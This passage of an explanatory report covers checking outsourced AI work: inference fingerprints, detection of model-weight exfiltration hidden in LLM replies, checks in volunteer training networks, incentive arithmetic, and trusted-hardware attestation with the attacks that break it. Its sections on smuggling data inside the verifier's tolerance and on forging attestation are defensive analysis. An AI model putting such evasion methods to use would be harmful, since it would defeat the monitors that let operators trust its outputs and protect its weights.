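A fingerprint passes if at most 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (which gives a number's rough size) and the remaining digits are close on average. Honest runs with different cards and software differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when the client secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it used a different model. The test classified every run correctly, but Ong and colleagues had chosen the limits after measuring the errors of honest runs. They expect smaller changes, such as slight fine-tuning, to be harder to detect. The gap between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic was also narrow.

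TOPLOC has a more serious gap. A client can generate the text with a small model, then use the large one only to process that text and compute the fingerprint. The fingerprint is genuine, but it can't be used to tell which model generated the text.

DiFR has the client and the checker use the same random numbers. To choose a token, common software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. With the same random numbers, the client and the checker should nearly always choose the same token, and in tests they did so more than 98 per cent of the time. Suppose the checker's totals are 8.31 for "cat" and 8.30 for "dog". A client that chose "dog" may just have rounded differently. If the total for "dog" is 5.00 instead, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

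Karvonen and colleagues found that, with false alarms limited to at most 1 per cent of cases, the checker needed about 300 tokens to detect nearly every client that had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits. Detecting a subtler saving, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version of DiFR compares compressed internal values instead and detects 4-bit parameters from two tokens, but it has the same gap as TOPLOC.

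Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. When the checker had to accept honest results from two kinds of graphics card for Qwen3-30B, its standard score couldn't reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the client's choices, though it could when the hardware matched. How much difference the checker must tolerate also depends on which software counts as honest. Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit storage did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main tests for this model.

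### What a cheat can hide inside the tolerance

A client can still choose among the answers that the tolerance allows. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token reply each have two acceptable versions. The client can hide a 20-bit message in its choice of versions, and seven such replies are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied this for a hacked machine in an AI company's data centre that smuggles out the model's parameters in ordinary replies. For Qwen3-30B, their checks left less than 0.5 per cent of the replies' capacity usable for hidden data. A thief who could otherwise steal a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days. (The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in its abstract and as 0.01 per cent in its introduction.)

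A checker that tests every reply also needs to limit false alarms over time. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, an honest machine has a 92 per cent chance of triggering at least one in 250 replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a running score that keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the checking continues. The score failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 replies. At 500 tokens per reply, a leak of 0.03 bits per token would total 3,750 bits over those replies, a tiny fraction of a large model but enough for 29 encryption keys.

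As with Kumar and colleagues' verification model, a client can change a classifier's borderline verdict while keeping the score within the tolerance allowed between its result and the re-run. The server can treat scores very close to the decision threshold as undecided and ask for other evidence.

### INTELLECT-2 and later networks

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a language model with 32 billion parameters, partly on graphics cards volunteered by strangers. The model practised on mathematics and programming problems, and the training favoured answers that earned a reward. The volunteers' machines produced the answers, and a trusted cluster used them to update the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Producing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates.

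Trusted validators checked a random sample of the submissions:

- The TOPLOC fingerprint had to match.
- An answer had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 0.1, so that clients couldn't save work by stopping early.
- The chosen tokens had to be reasonably likely under the large model. Text from a smaller model contains too many that the large one would rarely choose.
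- The client had to work on the problems that a formula assigned to it, so it couldn't pick easy ones.
- Rewards had to lie within the permitted range, and the file had to be readable.

If a file failed, the network rejected it, took the client's deposit and expelled the client. Making the fingerprints slowed clients by only about 1 per cent, and validation typically took less than a minute.

These checks cover most ways a client could save work, but they are weaker against a client that wants to influence the model. A range check can't detect a client that runs the model honestly and then reports a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. The validators could detect this by marking the answer themselves, which takes little work for a mathematics problem. The checks also don't control which random numbers the client uses, so it could produce several answers and send the one it prefers.

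Covenant-72B, a larger model from 2026, let strangers compute the training updates themselves, provided each participant had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics cards. According to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a validator applies some of the updates to the model and measures how much each one reduces the model's errors on small samples of text, without rerunning the training. An update should help more with the text that the network assigned to that participant than with other text. If it doesn't, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied somebody else's update. The network also rescales updates so that an unusually large one can't dominate the average.

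The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. This shows that open participation didn't ruin the training, but it is weak evidence against backdoors because, as in federated learning, an update could reduce the errors on ordinary text and still plant one. *Agora* (2026) describes a training network for consumer graphics cards. Its model learned almost as well as in a data centre although machines kept failing, but failures are easier to handle than deliberately false results.

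Most attacks that researchers describe target the checking methods rather than a particular running network. Many work because the service being checked can predict the check. If a customer tests a service only with randomness switched off, the service can run the proper model for those requests and one that needs less computation for the rest. If the checker looks only at how likely the words are on average, the service can use a compressed model and adjust its randomness until the average is right. Arun and colleagues note that other researchers have found many practical attacks on Proof-of-Learning, an older method in which the checker reruns the parts of training that changed the model most.

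Paying customers also get uneven results from different companies serving the same model. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version in how they used software tools. The tests couldn't distinguish cheating from badly configured software.

### When honesty pays

Networks that check only some jobs rely on penalties. Suppose a client has deposited a stake S and receives a reward R for a job that costs c to do. If it cheats by skipping the work, the network has a probability q of catching it, in which case the network withholds the reward and takes the stake.

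- An honest client earns R − c.
- A cheat earns R with probability 1 − q and loses S with probability q, for an average of R − q(R + S).

Honesty therefore pays when

q(R + S) > c.

With R = 1.2, c = 1 and S = 10, q must exceed 1/11.2, or 8.9 per cent. If a check always catches a false answer, the network needs to check about 9 per cent of jobs. With no stake (S = 0), it would need to check about 83 per cent.

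The stake must cover each job separately. Suppose a client instead deposits 10 once and accepts 100 jobs before the first verdict arrives. If it skips all the work, the network still pays for about 91 jobs and takes the deposit only once. The client expects to earn about 99, compared with 20 for honest work.

The market in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* avoids this by holding each payment for a period such as a week and taking all of a client's pending payments if it catches the client cheating. It uses a random number published after the client delivers its work to choose which jobs to check. With a one-week hold, a client that does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments at risk. If checks detect 90 per cent of false answers, checking one job in 12,600 is enough to remove any expected gain from cheating, even if cheating saves as much as the whole payment. A busier client has more to lose,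 so the market can check a smaller share of its jobs. Each client therefore needs about one check every three days, with a safety factor of two, however many jobs it does. New clients have no pending payments to lose, so the market checks their first jobs much more often.

### False accusations

A tolerance-based check sometimes fails an honest client. Let p be the share of jobs checked, d the chance that a check detects a cheat, and f the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest client. Honesty then pays better than cheating when

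p(d − f)(R + S) > c,

and an honest client makes a profit only if

pf(R + S) < R − c.

A checking rate p can satisfy both conditions only if f/(d − f) is less than (R − c)/c, which is 0.2 in the example. If d is 0.9, f must be below 0.15. This limit does not depend on the stake, because a larger stake lets the network check fewer jobs but makes each false accusation more expensive in the same proportion.

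*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* reaches a similar result under the stricter requirement that false accusations take no more than 1 per cent of an honest client's income. With d = 0.9, this limits the false-accusation rate to 0.9 per cent, slightly below the 1 per cent that Karvonen and colleagues allowed in their tests. An appeal to a second checker would help, unless the same unusual hardware caused both alarms.

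Customers can also provoke false accusations. Ong and colleagues warn that somebody could search for prompts that make rounding errors unusually large, so that honest clients fail the check.

### Checkers with nothing to find

A checker paid only with a share of the stakes it helps to confiscate earns nothing when nobody cheats. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and catching a false answer earns the checker the full stake of 10. Checking is then profitable only if more than 1 per cent of answers are false. Below that rate, checkers leave and cheating becomes profitable again, so the network has no stable state in which nobody cheats.

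A checker paid only a fee for every check can approve everything without looking. To prevent this, the network can plant false answers and reward checkers for catching them, much as Golle and Mironov planted known answers in a search. If 2 per cent of the answers sent for checking are planted and catching one earns 10, a checker who catches them all makes an average of 0.2 per check even when every client is honest. With 9 per cent of jobs checked, the network pays 0.018 per job, or 1.5 per cent of the client's reward. The planted answers have to resemble real cheating, or checkers will learn to recognise them.

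INTELLECT-2 avoided the problem by using its own validators, which leaves everyone else to trust the company that runs them.

### Gains outside the system

The deterrence condition assumes that cheating only saves the client the cost of the work. If a false answer is also worth G to somebody outside the network, the condition becomes q(R + S) > c + G. The stake then has to grow with G, as OPFL's deposits must. With G = 1,000 and a checking rate of 9 per cent, the stake would have to be about 11,000, which would keep out most people with one graphics card.

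Checking before anyone uses the answer works better, because an attacker who is caught gains nothing. But the network would have to check about 99 per cent of jobs, so it might as well check all of them. Checking can't catch a lie that fits inside the tolerance, so q is zero and no stake is large enough to deter it.

### A majority that wants its answers accepted

Akbari Nodehi and colleagues ask what a server can do if most clients are dishonest but want to be paid. Their server requests the same number from several clients. Honest answers contain a rounding error of at most 1 in either direction. If the highest and lowest answers are close enough, the server accepts the batch and uses their midpoint. The attacker wants a large error but also wants the server to accept the batch, because a rejected batch gives the attacker no payment and no influence.

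A server can sometimes do better by accepting answers that differ by more than honest answers could. Two honest answers can differ by at most 2. In one example with a single honest client, if the server sets 2 as the largest difference it will accept, the attacker's best reply leads it to accept only 37 per cent of batches, with a typical error of about 1.4. If the server raises the limit to 6.75, it accepts 81 per cent, but the typical error rises to about 3.2. The higher limit is better for this server because the example assumes that it values getting an answer highly.

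The attacker gains nothing by inventing more clients, because only the highest and lowest answers count. If the attacker supplies both, the honest answer lies between them, which tends to bring the midpoint closer to the truth.

The result depends on what the attacker wants. In another example, where the attacker cares less about acceptance and the server cares more about accuracy, the server accepts nothing. The basic analysis assumes the server knows the attacker's preferences. The server can learn a good limit by trial and error, but the proof covers only attackers who don't plan ahead to mislead it. The method could suit estimates that are useful even when somewhat wrong, but it offers little help with a verdict such as "adult" or "minor", which has no useful midpoint.

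### Checking what AI developers declare

The same methods could check an AI developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer would publish hashes of its checkpoints during training, and an inspector would later choose some stretches of the training to rerun. Arun and colleagues mention a related proposal by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which the inspector tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the data the developer says it had just used. They add that such methods lack rigorous guarantees.

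*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a secret model. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps, and the company commits to the values at the edges of every block. The customer later picks blocks at random. A protected enclave on the company's machines reruns them, so the customer never sees the parameters, and checks that the results match the committed values within a tolerance.

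A regulator could rerun a declared training run to confirm that it took place as described, but this can't reveal any runs the developer didn't declare. To find those, the regulator would need other evidence, such as a count of the developer's chips or records of their electricity use.

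## Hardware that vouches for the software it runs

Checking a job by re-running it repeats the work, and a cryptographic proof can multiply the work fifty times or more. Some processors can provide evidence about every job with much less overhead. They contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The hardware can sign a statement about which software the machine is running, a process called remote attestation. The server then trusts the chip's manufacturer instead of the owner.

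### How a chip attests to a program

Suppose a server sends a job to a volunteer whose computer has such a chip:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. It also certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The chip loads f into protected memory and computes a hash of its code and starting data, called a measurement. If the owner alters one instruction, the measurement changes.
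3. The server sends a fresh random number r, so the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The program computes y and gives the chip a hash of r, x and y. The chip signs a report that contains this hash, the measurement and the version of its own firmware.
5. The server checks the certificate, the signature and the hash. It compares the measurement with one from its own copy of f, and rejects firmware with known flaws.

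The last step is easy to leave incomplete because a genuine report about the wrong program also has a valid signature. dstack, a tool for running applications in protected virtual machines (simulated computers with their own operating systems), used to leave some of the checks to its users. Phala, the company behind dstack, has since made those checks mandatory.

Protection slows the computation only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 language models inside Intel's trusted execution environments. Throughput fell by less than 10 per cent, and latency rose by less than 20 per cent. On Nvidia's H100 graphics card, the slowdown was 4 to 8 per cent, and it shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. Attestation therefore adds far less computation than a proof, and less than having a second volunteer repeat the job.

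### One protected program, or a whole phone

Intel's SGX protects a single program, called an enclave, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Arm's TrustZone divides a phone's processor into an ordinary part and a secure part. Phone makers decide what runs in the secure part and mostly use it for small jobs such as protecting keys, so an app's classifier normally runs outside it.

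Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protection to graphics cards. The card checks that its owner hasn't tampered with its firmware, and customers can confirm that the card is genuine (Red Hat, 2026). These checks don't establish which model the card is running, so the server also needs a report on the program that controls the card. Intel offers a service that collects evidence from the processor and the card independently, then combines it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out that the Nvidia system has no public specifications, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess.

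If an age classifier ran in an enclave, the server could use a valid report to verify that this exact classifier returned "adult" for some input. But the operating system outside the enclave would still supply the picture.

Phone attestation covers more of the machine but in less detail. On Android, an app requests a signed verdict from Google's Play Integrity service, which draws on a key that Google places in the phone's protected hardware. Google's *Integrity verdicts* defines three main labels. On Android 13 and later, they mean the following:

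| Label | What it tells the server |
|---|---|
| Basic integrity | Google supplied the root key behind the phone's attestation. The owner may have unlocked the phone and installed another operating system. |
| Device integrity | The phone is a certified model, its startup software is locked, and it loaded a certified manufacturer's system. |
| Strong integrity | The same, and the phone has had security updates within the last year. |

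A separate field shows whether the app matches a version that Google Play distributed. The app can include a hash of its request, which the server must compare with the request it received. For an age check, the hash should cover the answer "adult", because the device's owner may be able to change the answer if the app obtains Google's verdict first and sends the answer in a separate message.

In Apple's App Attest, an app creates a key in the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server sends a one-time challenge, and Apple's service returns a certificate for the key. The app then signs important requests with it, and a counter rises each time so that the server can reject repeats. The certificate identifies the app by its registered name, not by a hash of its code. The server therefore relies on Apple's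 operating system to stop a modified app from using that name.

With either service, the server can conclude that an "adult" result probably came from the genuine app on a phone whose owner hasn't replaced the operating system. Neither service measures the classifier while it runs, but a locked phone makes it harder to install software that feeds the app a false video. An enclave does nothing to prevent that. For an age check, this protection may matter more than an exact measurement of the classifier.

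### From a valid signature to a correct answer

A valid signature supports the conclusion that the answer is right only with four further premises:

1. The key is secret, so a genuine chip signed the report.
2. The program that the chip measured is the one that ran, and it computes f correctly.
3. The input came from the right source and nobody altered it on the way.
4. The output came from this run, on this machine, in reply to this request.

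Each premise has failed in practice.

Researchers have extracted the keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained a signing key from an Intel machine with fully updated software. They could then sign reports for programs running unprotected on any computer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret seed behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. AMD derives a different key from this seed for each firmware version, so someone with the seed can make a chip running outdated firmware appear fully updated. Keys have leaked from Android phones too, and Google publishes a list of those it has revoked.

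The second premise can fail because the program has a bug. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, stresses that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. In *A Tale of Two Worlds* (2019), Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues found 35 flaws in eight toolkits for building protected programs. The flaws were in how the programs handled data from the untrusted system outside. A program with such a flaw still has the expected measurement.

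The program can also change after the chip measures it. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes to counter cheating in Linux games with attestation from a separate security chip found in many PCs. The system hashes files as they start, so it can't detect code that a player injects into a running game. The StackWarp flaw, which researchers in Germany disclosed in January 2026, let the operator of an AMD server redirect a protected program while it ran (The Hacker News, *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs*, 2026).

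Prepared videos, like those that Zhang and colleagues used against face-verification apps, violate the third premise. A locked phone blocks the easiest ways to inject them, but an attacker can still play them on a screen in front of the phone's camera.

The fourth premise fails when genuine evidence describes the wrong machine. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from another computer's Nvidia card as their own and passed the check while running an AI application with no protection. This worked because Nvidia's reports didn't tie a card to a particular protected virtual machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025).

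A related weakness affects connections to attested servers, where the user's device does the verifying. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers work by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. They found that a client could check a legitimate server but end up sending its encrypted data to a malicious one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

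On phones, one device can sign for modified copies of an app running on many others. In the Apple developer forum post *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, Lou asked how this was possible after hearing a company presentation acknowledge it. An Apple engineer replied that "compromised device" meant one that somebody sets up solely for this purpose. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) recommends a "fraud metric", which estimates how many keys a device has had certified in the past 30 days. The metric would probably reveal a phone that signs for 500 strangers, but probably not one that signs for its owner's two friends.

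### Attacks by someone who has the machine

Trusted execution environments encrypt a server's memory. In 2020, researchers estimated that equipment for tapping that memory cost about $170,000. Three attacks published in 2025 cost far less, each using a small device placed between the processor and memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the first two, Battering RAM and WireTap, at $50 to $1,000. The third, TEE.fail, was published in October 2025 and used second-hand equipment that a hobbyist could buy for under $1,000.

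In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device from $159 worth of parts that makes a server keep using old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, they could start a virtual machine with any program and obtain a valid report with a trusted program's measurement. An attacker also needs control of the server's software and a few minutes with the hardware, both of which the server's owner already has.

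Other attacks in 2026 needed no equipment. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) describes one that succeeded every time and let the operator of an AMD server forge reports.

| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4, an older type of memory | Outside the threat model |
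| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Outside the threat model |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5; Nvidia's attestation indirectly | Outside the threat model |
| StackWarp (2026) | None | AMD SEV-SNP on five generations of processor | Software updates |
| Fabricked (2026) | None | AMD SEV-SNP, confirmed on the Zen 5 generation | Firmware updates |
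| DDRop (2026) | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Outside the threat model |

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia told Goodin that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduces the risk to its cards. Intel declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, but recommended a stronger memory-protection mode on newer chips against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode limits what DDRop can do to other people's virtual machines, but De Meulemeester and colleagues say it doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machines.

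The vendors' position makes some sense for a cloud data centre, where guards and locked doors keep most attackers away from the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* states explicitly that the customer must trust the host, among others, not to attack the hardware, and argues that the recent attacks confirm that choice. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Some of the marketing supports that view; Goodin quotes Nvidia as claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

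When a server relies on a stranger's computer, it needs protection from the person with physical access to that computer. A threat model that excludes physical attacks therefore leaves out the main adversary. Chuang and colleagues found this mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone with a valid report join. One of them, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month, so a $1,000 attack could easily pay for itself. A volunteer who wants to climb a ranking has much less reason to attempt one.

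The attacks in the table target server chips, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop is not a concern for everyday laptops and phones. But phones have their own flaws, and the *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept* from Germany's interior ministry (BMI) provides for a digital identity wallet to block the use of keys on phones with known serious vulnerabilities.

A full repair would need new hardware. Intel's early SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption that could also detect old data, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes. Its server chips protect up to a terabyte with a weaker method. Intel told Goodin that full protection would add significantly to the cost. A small age classifier would have fitted in the older chips' protected memory, but Intel has dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors.

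Most of the other remedies depend on knowing where the machine is. After WireTap, the blockchain service Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and kept a list of trusted ones. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud company, host the machine when either side has a reason to cheat. These remedies could work for rented servers, but a volunteer project can't move its volunteers' computers into a guarded building.

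### Whether services may refuse modified devices

Attestation lets a service refuse any device whose owner has changed its software. Google says that apps using Play Integrity see over 80 per cent less unauthorised use than other apps, according to Android Authority. This comparison is weak evidence of what attestation achieves, because companies that adopt it may also have better defences overall, and it leaves out how many honest customers the apps turned away. Still, attestation plausibly stops a lot of ordinary fraud, because most people who download a modified app can't extract a key.

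Attestation can also be less intrusive than the alternatives. Some game companies require players to install anti-cheat software that runs with the highest privileges on their computers. *TPM-Attest* proposes replacing this software with attestation.

The main objection is that people should be able to decide what runs on a device they own. Some replace Android with a version that has stronger privacy protections or still gets updates after the manufacturer stops providing them. GrapheneOS, one such system, concentrates on security but can't get Google's device-integrity label because Google hasn't certified it. A certified phone last updated eleven months ago can get even the strong label. The labels are therefore a poor measure of how secure a phone is for its owner, though a server can learn something from them about whether the owner could have tampered with an app.

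The objection is stronger when people have no easy alternative. BMI's guidelines for the German identity wallet require the strong label on phones with Android 13 or later, even if the wallet doesn't come from Google's app store. A private company's certification rules would then help determine who can use a public service.

In 2023 Google engineers proposed extending attestation to websites. Under Web Environment Integrity, a site could request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device. The engineers wanted to help sites detect automated ad clicks, fake accounts and cheating in games. Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed the plan. Critics feared that sites would reject unapproved browsers and operating systems, and eventually people who use ad blockers. But the engineers said they didn't intend to interfere with browser extensions.

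To discourage sites from excluding people, the engineers considered having browsers withhold the statement on a small share of visits. If browsers withheld it 5 per cent of the time, a site that refused everyone without a statement would lose 5 per cent of its honest visitors. The site would probably let them in, and a bot could then get in by omitting the statement too. The site could still detect fraud in bulk, for example if 60 per cent of the clicks on one advertisement came without a statement. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower one for media players embedded in Android apps.

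Seth Schoen of EFF suggested a more radical compromise in 2003, in *Trusted Computing*. With "owner override", the owner could make a computer attest to software it wasn't running. Attestation would still help owners discover that an intruder had changed their machines, but no server could use it against the owner's wishes. Owner override would therefore also make attestation useless for detecting a false "adult" result.

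A service can limit the harm by treating a failed attestation as a warning instead of a reason to refuse service. Apple advises developers to assess the risk before blocking anyone. An age-checking website could offer people with modified phones another way to prove their age, such as a credit-card check. Refusing them would exclude adults who use GrapheneOS.
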